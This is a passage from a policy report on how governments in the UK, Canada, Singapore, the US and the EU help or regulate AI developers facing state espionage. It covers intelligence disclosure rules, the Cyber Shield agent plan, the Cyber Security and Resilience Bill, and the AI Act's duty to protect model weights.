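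Neither year's headline figures include the exact share of incidents attributed to states. For 2025, the NCSC linked a "substantial proportion" of incidents to advanced persistent threat actors, according to National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*. That term covers capable criminal groups as well as states, so it doesn't show how many of the attackers were spies.

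Horne gave a firmer number in a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), shortened the period to five months and attributed all 200 incidents to states. Horne's figures imply about 150 state-linked incidents in a year.

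The 75% figure covers only infrastructure, where states may want to prepare for sabotage as well as steal, so the share could be quite different among AI developers. The figure also excludes undetected intrusions, which probably include those by the most skilful spies.

### How far this stops a patient state intruder

The best evidence that mass services help against state espionage is how attackers get in. According to Martin, the NCSC said in its 2026 review that even state-linked hackers often exploited flaws for which the victim had not installed an existing fix. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of real accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote-access services. A company that acts on its weekly list of weaknesses and installs updates promptly would close some of those routes.

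That evidence concerns methods and does not show that the NCSC's services work against states. Intelligence officers use easy methods while they are available, but an agency that badly wants one company's secrets can switch to harder ones. It might spend months befriending an administrator, or use a flaw that no scanner detects. The sample is also biased, because investigators find careless intrusions more easily than careful ones.

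The NCSC's headline figures count alerts and incidents, so they don't show whether Early Warning helps companies find state intruders sooner. A convincing test would compare how long intruders went undetected in similar companies with and without the service. Cyber Essentials and the free services belong around the first two of RAND's five security levels. An AI developer that wants to defend against a top-tier state has to build or buy nearly all the protection above those levels itself.

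Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at RUSI, wrote after the 2025 review that the NCSC was doing what it could "within its limited mandate", and doubted that the UK's strategy was moving fast enough.

### Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre

The government's October 2026 budget provided £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of tasks without step-by-step instructions. It set aside another £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

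Cyber Shield would use red agents to probe systems for weaknesses, as an attacker would, and blue agents to defend them. If a blue agent at a water company noticed malware contacting an unfamiliar domain, it could block the domain and alert agents elsewhere. An agent at an AI developer could block the same domain seconds later. A spy who reused equipment between targets would lose access to many of them at once. Under Early Warning, the AI developer might hear about the domain the next day.

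Much of the planned Cyber Shield does not exist yet. British networks are already scanned in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not exist, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, wants the capability operating within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, but the plan the NCSC published in July has no timeline.

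Martin says the NCSC will supply the platform and the threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents. The owner of a system would authorise an agent to make changes on it, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. So far this looks like an ordinary security product that receives threat intelligence from the government.

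Accounts of the July plan differ on who would control the agents that run national operations. ITPro describes agents under the control and authority of individual organisations. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that act either "on behalf of the UK" or under an organisation's control, within limits that owners, government bodies or regulators may set. On ITPro's account, a company could presumably refuse an operation on its own servers, but on Computer Weekly's, someone else might decide. Before installing an agent, an AI developer would want to know in writing who decides, and to have a way to switch the agent off.

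It would also want to know what the agent could reach. Software that can change a network in real time needs extensive access, and an attacker who took over the shared platform might gain that access at every member. The idea may not work at all for the most sensitive systems. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a network with no outside connections, where an agent that trades information with other organisations could not operate normally. A developer could use Cyber Shield on its office laptops but not on the machines that hold the weights.

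Practitioners have a more basic objection. Many attacks succeed because of weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration, the security tester Michael Jepson told Computer Weekly, and an AI agent might not flag any of these as a technical flaw. One critic told SecurityBrief UK that the NCSC's announcement "contains its own rebuttal", because the NCSC admitted that basic failings persist and then proposed autonomous agents to fix them. This seems a little unfair, since overworked staff are one reason updates are delayed, and an agent that could install them safely would help.

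The government's own trials give the idea some support. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot of frontier AI models on government systems. Officials then extended it to live networks, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. But the government article *When AI leaves the lab* explains that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that the best findings still relied heavily on human experts. A NERV Centre would therefore not help a 300-person company by sending it 400 unsorted warnings.

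AI developers have an unusual place in these plans because the government wants them as suppliers. Jarvis asked them in April to develop national defences with the state, and the NCSC invited frontier labs to become partners, as Conventus Law noted in *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* that the first tests will take place in government and critical sectors, so developers could help build Cyber Shield some time before it protects them.

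### The delayed National Cyber Action Plan

The government's strategy for defending the wider economy, the National Cyber Action Plan, had not appeared by 5 December 2026. Ministers first intended to publish it by the end of 2025. They postponed a launch in July when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister, and missed another target in mid-November (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). Officials were by then aiming for 9 December. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has also moved slowly, and enforcement is not expected before 2028.

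Ministers have announced some of the plan's contents in advance. It will ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Both measures need legislation. Small and medium-sized firms will share £90 million of support, including access to NCSC services. Jarvis had already announced £90 million in April, partly for the same purpose, so this is probably not new money.

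These measures address extortion much more than espionage. A large AI developer would have to report a ransomware attack, but the reporting rule as announced would not cover a spy secretly copying its model weights, because no ransom is demanded. The £90 million could help a start-up with basic cyber security.

Horne's June lecture suggests that the full plan may contain something more relevant to AI developers. He divided the work into "near", "mid" and "far" space. Near space is the defence of individual organisations, and mid space is the cloud, technology and telecoms infrastructure they share, most of which is privately owned. The government would work with the owners to make this infrastructure more secure and to disrupt attackers who use it. An AI developer that trains in a rented data centre could benefit without signing up to anything. The benefit will depend on what the cloud companies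 agree to do and who pays them to do it.

### GCHQ's interest in undisclosed flaws

Horne's far space is offensive action against adversaries. GCHQ gathers intelligence by hacking foreign computers, while its defensive arm, the NCSC, helps British companies keep intruders out. These jobs often support each other, because people who break into networks know what defenders overlook. They conflict when GCHQ discovers a software flaw that the maker does not know about.

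If GCHQ tells a software maker about a flaw, every customer can get a fix, including British AI developers and any foreign ministry GCHQ wanted to spy on. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it, but so can anyone else who finds it. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix by then, but many organisations had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt hospitals across England.

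GCHQ replied officially in 2018 by publishing an outline of the equities process, which it uses to make these choices. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and keeps one secret only if there is an overriding intelligence reason. A panel of experts, including some from the NCSC, considers whether a fix is possible, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how much damage others could do with it. Harder cases go to a more senior board. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process.

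GCHQ has also disclosed some flaws instead of keeping them for its own use. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a serious flaw in older versions of Windows that malware could have used to spread from machine to machine, as WannaCry did.

Sceptics can reply that GCHQ benefits from keeping flaws secret and also decides whether to do so. The commissioner's oversight is a real check, but outsiders cannot examine individual decisions. The process also exempts some flaws, such as those in products that the maker no longer supports. An AI developer cannot find out whether GCHQ is keeping secret a flaw in software that the developer uses.

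For most companies this risk is small compared with that of updates they have not installed. It is more serious for a developer facing a top-tier state, because such an attacker is the most likely to find the same flaw independently. AI also strengthens the case for disclosure. Big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to figures Horne gave in November. If software can find flaws that quickly, a secret one is less likely to stay secret, and GCHQ gets less time to use it while British companies remain exposed. The choice of whether to disclose a flaw could arise far more often with the NERV Centre, since a search for weaknesses across the economy may well turn up flaws unknown to the makers.

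## Sharing secret intelligence with companies

In an intelligence disclosure, an agency tells one company what it knows about a threat to that company. For example, an official might tell an AI developer's security chief that a particular foreign service wants the company's training code and has sent someone to befriend the engineers who write it. Disclosure differs from general advice on how spies recruit people online, from MI5's Espionage Alert, which named one institute to all its readers, and from the NCSC's Early Warning service, which checks a company's internet addresses against a list.

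A company that received secret intelligence about a threat to it would know what to guard and whom to guard it from. But secrecy rules, and sometimes the law, discourage agencies from sharing that intelligence.

### Why agencies hold back

When an agency shares intelligence with a company, it usually worries most about exposing its source. Suppose that only four people in a foreign intelligence office know about a plan to approach an AI developer through a consultancy. If the developer suddenly cuts off the consultancy, all four come under suspicion, and one of them may be the agency's informant. Officials can leave out the details that point to the source, but the company may need those details, because every AI developer already knows that foreign states are interested in AI.

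Most company staff have no security clearance, and a start-up may have no cleared staff at all. An agency may be able to brief one cleared executive, but that executive cannot then tell the engineers why they have to rebuild a server.

Privacy law matters most when the threat involves a person, because if an agency is wrong about an employee, that person may lose their job over evidence they never see. A mistake about a hostile internet address only leads the company to block some harmless traffic.

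Warning only some developers may also be unfair to their competitors. A developer that gets a warning can protect itself while its rivals remain exposed. The warning may also be commercially useful. If an agency tells one developer which training technique a spy stole from another, that developer learns that the technique was worth stealing.

### Canada's 2024 disclosure law

Canada has written unusually specific rules on this. Its security service, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), could once give most companies only unclassified, general information. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities* lists two exceptions that covered companies. CSIS could reveal more if it reasonably expected to collect new information in return, or if the disclosure would reduce a particular threat, but not simply to make a company harder to spy on. The second exception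 required reasonable grounds to believe that the threat existed, and sometimes a Federal Court warrant.

Business leaders were "left fending for themselves", according to the Business Council of Canada's *New national security law urgently needed* (2024). The council is a lobby group that wanted the law changed, but the government agreed with it about the gap. Parliament passed Bill C-70, and since 20 June 2024 section 19 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024) has let CSIS disclose information to any person or organisation to build resilience against threats to Canada's security. It sets three conditions:

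- CSIS has already given the information to a federal department or agency whose work it concerns.
- The information includes no personal details of a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada, apart from the person receiving it.
- It does not name any Canadian company or organisation, apart from the one receiving it.

Section 19 does not require the recipient to have a security clearance. In the government's example, CSIS gives a newly appointed territorial minister classified information about how and why a foreign state is targeting them.

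If a disclosure fails the conditions on names and personal details, CSIS needs approval from the Minister of Public Safety. The minister can approve disclosure to anyone if it is essential in the public interest and that interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. CSIS must then report the disclosure to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog. Before 2024, CSIS could use this process to share information only with ministers and federal officials.

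CSIS made 28 resilience disclosures in 2024, according to its emailed reply to journalists, *Narwhal/IJF interview request* (2025). The recipients included religious and cultural communities and other levels of government as well as businesses, so fewer than 28 disclosures went to companies. Although the law was in force for only about half of that year, 28 is very few for a whole country, and the figure does not show whether any recipient stopped a spy. By 22 October 2025, CSIS had never used the minister's power to approve a wider disclosure.

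CSIS decides whether to disclose information, and the minister decides in the harder cases. A company can ask for information but has no right to it. CSIS was also considering a formal body for sharing information outside government, the Canada Security Alliance Council, but in October 2025 this was still a concept.

### Singapore's briefings for infrastructure owners

Singapore gives classified information to a fixed group, the owners of critical information infrastructure (the computer systems behind essential services). K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, announced the policy in October 2025, after the authorities found a hacking group called UNC3886 in some of those systems. The government had never before shared such material with organisations in critical sectors, including energy, telecommunications and finance, according to The Star's *Singapore gov't to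 share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors* (2025). Shanmugam's speech, published by the Ministry of Home Affairs as *Singapore International Cyber Week*, describes the sharing as already under way. That year the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) also called in the chief executives of all the infrastructure owners for a classified briefing, according to Teo's *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo* (2025).

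Canada's conditions limit what the agency may say, while Singapore also puts legal limits on the recipient. System owners who receive intelligence must comply with the Official Secrets Act, and officials remove details that could harm national security or foreign relations, according to a parliamentary answer from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025). The ministry added that owners remain accountable for the security of their systems because they own them and make the decisions about them. Companies therefore have to pay for acting on intelligence that the state gathers at its own expense.

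The scheme was still running in July 2026, when Minister Josephine Teo promised that the CSA would keep sharing classified intelligence. She also told owners to build their own capacity to use it and to pass on what they learned (Teo, 2026, *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo*).

Singapore has since tried to get companies to share earlier. A new unit in the defence ministry's technology agency encourages them to exchange "weak signals", meaning suspicious data that nobody has yet proved malicious. According to the agency's chief executive, Darren Teo, infrastructure operators used to contact only their IT vendor when something went wrong (Devaraj, 2026, *Sharing 'weak signals' early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics*). Companies worried about data privacy and competition, so the agency has begun to set out in written agreements who may exchange what, including one it signed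 with Google Cloud Security on 9 October 2026.

Darren Teo says that defenders now detect and handle these attacks more effectively. He gave no figures, and he runs the agency responsible.

An AI developer would not receive the classified briefings unless it owned critical infrastructure. However, the CSA also holds regular intelligence exchanges with some large developers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business), and it is considering tiers in which more trusted partners receive more sensitive material, according to Ong (2026), in *Cyber Public*. Tiers make sense for the agency because trust takes years to build, but a two-year-old developer with equally valuable model weights would start in the bottom tier.

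### American agencies and the AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign spies. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's statement that the spies "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people". The quoted passages do not name any company or explain what the NSA shares.

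The NSA was also responding to reports that it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. It denied slowing down technology but did not say whether it had made the request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it did, AI developers have an awkward relationship with the agency, because a developer that depends on the NSA for warnings may find it harder to refuse its other requests, even if nobody links the two.

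US military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call that help "often one-sided", according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Stephanie Crowe, the head of Australia's cyber security centre, acknowledged to GovCIO Media that companies there also sometimes give the government information and never hear whether it was useful. She said Australia had worked hard to give more feedback and had passed a law letting the government use what companies share only for security purposes.

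Agencies have sources to protect, but that is a weak excuse for not telling a company whether its own report helped.

US law has done more to encourage companies to share information than to make agencies share it in return. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. In February 2026 a Washington think tank, FDD (2026), complained that Congress was extending the act only for short periods. Another, CNAS (2026), argued in March that sharing would fall sharply without the act's protections, and that AI companies needed to take part because their models can find software flaws at scale. But the act concerns cyber threats, so extending it permanently would not help much against a spy who cultivates an engineer in person.

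Large developers are meanwhile building their own counterintelligence teams to find spies and stop them. Anthropic hired 33 people for its team in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000, which most small developers could not afford. These former officers can recognise when a foreign spy is approaching staff and know whom to call in government, but they no longer see secret reports.

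### The Nvidia affair

The executives' complaint came out during a scandal at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. Much of the reporting is still allegation. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that a senior executive at Megaspeed International, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). US officials allegedly suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security, and she and Huang allegedly had an affair. Nvidia called the contact ordinary business, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026). China rejected the report, according to the headline of Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). On 8 December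 the New York Times alleged that more Megaspeed executives had been in touch with the ministry, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency* (2026).

The consequences at Nvidia are better established. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) reports that Huang resigned and that the board later reinstated him at President Trump's behest. In November, the board was examining whether the relationship had compromised any secrets, according to *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026). Trump has said that the FBI is investigating, but an investigation does not show that any secret reached China.

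The important question for intelligence disclosure is who received a warning. The Free Press Journal reported that officials had briefed Trump, who did not act, and that a classified memo about the concerns also reached the commerce secretary (*Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns Over Nvidia CEO*, 2026). If these reports are right, the intelligence reached the top of the government, but it is much less clear whether anyone gave Nvidia's board a usable warning. Eichensehr and Deeks want Congress to find out whether there are "other Nvidias", meaning important companies that are at risk of espionage and do not know it.

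The allegations also expose a practical difficulty in warning a company. An agency normally does this through the company's security chief, who may report to the chief executive. If the chief executive is the target, the agency needs someone else to call, such as an independent director, and it would be much easier to agree on that person in advance.

### When a spy cultivates a researcher

Suppose an agency learns that a foreign intelligence officer is befriending a researcher at a 300-person AI developer in order to ask for secrets later. The officer poses as a recruiter for a consultancy registered abroad and has paid the researcher for two harmless phone calls. An intercepted message shows that the third call will be about how the company trains its models. The researcher probably does not know who is paying.

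Countries differ in what they let an agency tell a company. In the UK, the Security Service Act 1989 lets MI5 disclose information when its work requires this, but disclosures that an employer would use to decide whether to hire or keep someone must follow rules that a minister has approved. In the US, officials can normally show classified material only to people who have a clearance and a need to know it. To share it with anyone else, they have to declassify it or prepare a version without the secrets.

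| Legal setting | What the agency may say, and to whom |
|---|---|
| Canada before June 2024 | It may give the company a general briefing. It may say more if this should reduce the threat or bring in new information. |
| Canada now, without the minister | It may describe the approach to the company and name the foreign consultancy. It may name the officer only if the officer is outside Canada and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. It may tell the researcher what it knows about the researcher. |
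| Canada now, with the minister's approval | It may also give the company the researcher's name. |
| Singapore's classified scheme | It may brief owners of critical infrastructure, so most AI developers fall outside. The scheme is for cyber attacks, and recruitment of staff is not its main concern. |
| United States | It may give the classified details to a cleared person at the company who needs them, and a declassified warning to others. |
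| United Kingdom | It may tell the company or the researcher what MI5's work requires, with extra rules if the employer would use the information to decide about the job. |

Canada's reform makes less difference in this case because CSIS already knows of a particular threat, so it could probably have used its older power to reduce threats, which it still has. The new power is more useful earlier, when CSIS knows that a foreign service is interested in the company but has not yet seen the service approach anyone.

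If the agency tells the researcher first, one who has been fooled can stop taking the officer's calls and report them, and the employer never has to see a secret file. But if the researcher is knowingly helping the officer, the warning gives them time to delete the evidence. An agency that suspects this would do better to involve the police.

What the employer may do depends partly on whether it knows the target's name. If it has only a description of the approach, it can still act without guessing who the target is. It can brief the whole research team, ask everyone to declare paid outside work, check who needs access to the training code, and review activity on its own systems within its monitoring policy and local privacy law.

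If the company does have the name, it can talk to the researcher and temporarily limit their access to the most sensitive material while it finds out what happened. It has no general right to search the researcher's private phone or email. A researcher has not committed misconduct just because a foreign intelligence officer is interested in them, though taking undeclared consultancy fees may breach their employment contract. In the UK, an employer that dismisses someone with enough service to claim unfair dismissal has to show a fair reason and a reasonable process, which is hard if the only evidence is secret. Many American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but they cannot dismiss them because of their national origin.

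### Suspicion by nationality

The Canadian rule against naming people protects the researcher's privacy, but it can put colleagues under suspicion. A manager who hears that Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit someone on a team of twelve may start watching the two members born in China, even though the intelligence officer may have chosen a British colleague who has debts and better access.

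The US government has made this kind of mistake on a larger scale. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over their funding. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding links to China, and dropped the case a year later because they could no longer prove it. The department ended the initiative in 2022. A senior official said the programme had created a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

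The UK's Equality Act 2010 offers some protection against discrimination based on nationality or national origins. It has an exception for national security, but only for proportionate measures. An employer that restricted every Chinese-born engineer because of one vague warning would have trouble meeting that test.

In Canada, the minister has to weigh the invasion of privacy before CSIS makes a disclosure, and the watchdog receives a report afterwards. These safeguards do not control what a manager does with the warning, and the employee may never learn that CSIS disclosed anything. Agencies could reduce the danger by describing the recruiter's method and the information wanted, and mentioning the country only when this helps the company. The employer could apply any new restriction to everyone with the same access and hear the employee's side before making a lasting decision.

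Ignoring foreign ties completely would also be risky, because some governments pressure people through relatives who still live in the country. A developer can ask all its staff whether anyone is pressuring them and offer help if so, which fits the NPSA and NCSC's advice to make reporting blame-free.

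## Which companies count as essential, and what they must do

Singapore gives classified briefings only to owners of critical infrastructure, so a company can hear them only if officials have already designated it as essential. Designation usually brings duties, such as reporting attacks by a deadline, and sometimes priority help. A law may designate every company of a certain type and size, or it may let an official name companies one at a time. Israel's "essential organisations" and the assets in Australia's infrastructure law are similar categories.

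### Three reasons to call a company essential

Most laws designate a company as essential because of the harm that would result if its service stopped. When a power station fails, hospitals and trains may stop working too, and the state pays for some of the damage. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that a cyber attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add more than £30 billion to public borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025).

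A state could instead decide which companies are essential by how valuable their secrets would be to a thief. The UK does this for contractors that keep classified government material on their own premises, which must have a security clearance. But the clearance is there to protect the government's secrets, so a company that holds only its own secrets does not need one, even if they are equally valuable.

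A third reason is that the technology would be dangerous if misused. A British laboratory that keeps anthrax must notify the government under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and the police can order it to improve its security, even though closing it for a month would cause the country little disruption.

AI developers look much more like the laboratory than the power station. If a leading chatbot went down for a day, some businesses would lose money, but many could switch to a rival. If a foreign state copied the model's weights, the chatbot would keep working as usual. Outages will matter more as hospitals and banks build services on AI models. But a law about outages would protect only the models that customers already use, and a developer's most valuable model may be unreleased.

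### The UK's data centres

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first new category since 2015. It promised operators priority access to the NCSC and other security agencies, and a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats. The designation created no new legal duties, so operators got this help without being charged or inspected.

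When ministers designated data centres in 2024, they had in mind protecting hospital records and financial data from outages, cyber attacks and bad weather. An AI developer that rents space in a data centre benefits somewhat from the building's better protection, but the priority access belongs to the operator. The decision did not designate the companies whose models run there.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

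The Bill would add legal duties by amending regulations from 2018 that cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and some digital services. The government told Parliament "We regulate only where we must" when it presented the Bill, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025 and brought it back for a second session in May 2026, according to a newsletter from DSIT (2026), then the science and technology ministry. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

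It would cover four kinds of company besides the traditional utilities:

- Data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business.
- Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies, which the 2018 regulations already reach.
- Managed service providers, which look after other organisations' IT. According to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus of government’s Cyber Security and*, they count if they connect to the customer's systems, on site or remotely.
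- Critical suppliers, which a regulator names individually because an essential service depends on them.

The rules on digital and managed services leave out most small firms. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, admitted in February that size is an imperfect guide to risk, and said that regulators could apply the rules to smaller firms by naming them as critical suppliers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

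A data centre or managed service provider would have to take proportionate measures against risks to its systems. It would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours, with both going to the NCSC. It would then have to tell any customers who had probably been harmed. For the worst failures, the Bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies would pay for their own compliance. Regulators could also charge them fees under clause 17, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

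Critical suppliers face more uncertainty, because ministers would set their duties in later regulations. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, complained to MPs that a supplier could be designated without having matching baseline duties.

The most useful change for countering espionage is a broader definition of a reportable incident. Under the 2018 regulations, operators must report an attack only if it significantly disrupts the service, so they need not report a spy who quietly copies files. The Bill extends reporting to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would also make operators consider whether an attacker had compromised any data about the service, where the earlier text mentioned only data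 about its users. The theft of a power company's network plans would then count towards the decision to report.

The Bill would also let the Secretary of State order a regulated company to act, for example by disconnecting equipment, if a threat to its systems endangered national security. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In August the government proposed a further power over suppliers, which could include a ban on buying from risky ones (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). All these orders can go only to companies in the Bill's categories, so a minister who learned that spies were inside an AI developer's network could not use the Bill to direct the developer unless it was already covered.

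Nobody can measure the law's effect until it is in force, but the 2018 regulations are a limited precedent. A government review in 2022 found that just over half of essential-service operators had updated or strengthened their security policies since those regulations took effect. This shows some response to legal duties, though changes to written policies may not prevent espionage.

### Attempts to bring AI into the Bill

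In July 2026 parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Peers then proposed several ways to fill it, in amendments based on different reasons for designation.

Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones wanted to add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services, alongside search engines. They said they were testing whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents, which was evidently unclear. Lord Clement-Jones also proposed letting AISI set standards for some frontier AI systems, inspect them and suspend their use. These powers would apply to systems whose capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. The amendment would therefore cover systems because of the danger they pose, but the standards would concern the safety of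 the AI system, and the amendment does not specifically require the developer to protect its weights.

Lord Birt's proposal could have done more to address espionage. The Bill lets ministers add an activity to the regime if it is essential to the economy or daily life. His proposal would also have let them add one because of its impact on national security or defence. Ministers could then have added the training of advanced models, even before services such as hospitals relied on them. Another amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, called for a review of "strategically important entities" outside the rules, but it used a test similar to the Bill's, whether an attack would badly affect the economy or society.

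In October, the UK government said it would explore changes to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including AI systems that escape human control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In a statement to Parliament, Narayan argued that the state could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

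A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and says consultation and detailed regulations will follow. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Under either interpretation, the main concern is what AI might do to British networks. Regulations that ministers have not yet written may determine whether the theft of a developer's weights would count as an AI incident.

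### NIS2, the EU's equivalent

Clifford Chance's *Cyber Security and Resilience (network and information systems) Bill issued by UK* (2025) compares the Bill to NIS2, the EU directive on network and information security. NIS2 covers medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, cloud computing and data centres. It classes them as "essential" or "important" entities, and regulators supervise the essential ones more closely. The maximum fine for an essential entity is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

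The deadlines resemble the British ones, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72, and a final report about a month later. But under NIS2, the national response team or regulator should reply to the company within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the company asks for it. The response team must also provide extra technical support on request.

NIS2 might cover AI developers as research organisations. Its list of important sectors includes those whose main goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. That fits a laboratory that spends most of its effort on training models, though a company that mainly sells subscriptions could argue that research is only a means to its business. The directive cites researchers' importance in value chains as a reason for including them, which is closer to protecting valuable work than to keeping essential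 services running.

Protection has varied from country to country because each member state has to write NIS2 into its own law. The deadline for doing so was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 states that they had not fully done it.

### The AI Act's duty to protect models

Another EU law, the AI Act, explicitly covers the model itself, which is what a spy would steal. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Commission can also designate models below that line. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

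A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to:

1. Set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, disloyal insiders and any other attackers it expects.
2. Keep a record of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and limit who and what can reach them.
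3. Check the backgrounds of people who could get at the weights, and look for attempts to smuggle them out.
4. Bring in outside experts to test whether all this works.
5. Report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it.

The attackers named in the code correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The code covers state spies only if the developer "expects" them, so a developer has some room to decide how far up the scale to go. But any frontier developer would now have trouble explaining why it did not expect them.

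The code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because a thief could do little with the stolen model that they couldn't do with the free one. It makes less sense for protecting against espionage, because the exempt model might still have cost its developer $50 million, and the training code stored with it might be worth more.

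Under Article 55 and the code, the developer has to defend its own networks and find the money, staff and intelligence about attackers to do so. The AI Office receives reports and judges whether the developer did enough, but it has no team that keeps intruders out of company networks.

### One developer and its landlord

Suppose a 300-person AI developer in London rents computers from a cloud company, which runs them in its own 20-megawatt data centre in England. The developer has trained a model above the EU's threshold and sells access to it online in the UK and the EU. Its subsidiary in Paris does some of the research. The cloud company also serves EU customers.

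| Rule | The developer | Its landlord |
|---|---|---|
| UK infrastructure designation of 2024 | Not covered | Covered as a data centre operator |
| UK Bill, clause 4: data centres | Not covered, because it does not run one | Covered, because 20 megawatts exceeds both thresholds |
| UK Bill, clause 7: digital services | Unclear, because online access to a model might count as a cloud service | Covered as a cloud company |
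| UK Bill, clause 9: managed services | Covered only if it looks after customers' IT through access to their systems | Covered only if it does the same |
| UK Bill, clause 12: critical suppliers | Covered only if a regulator names it | Already regulated |
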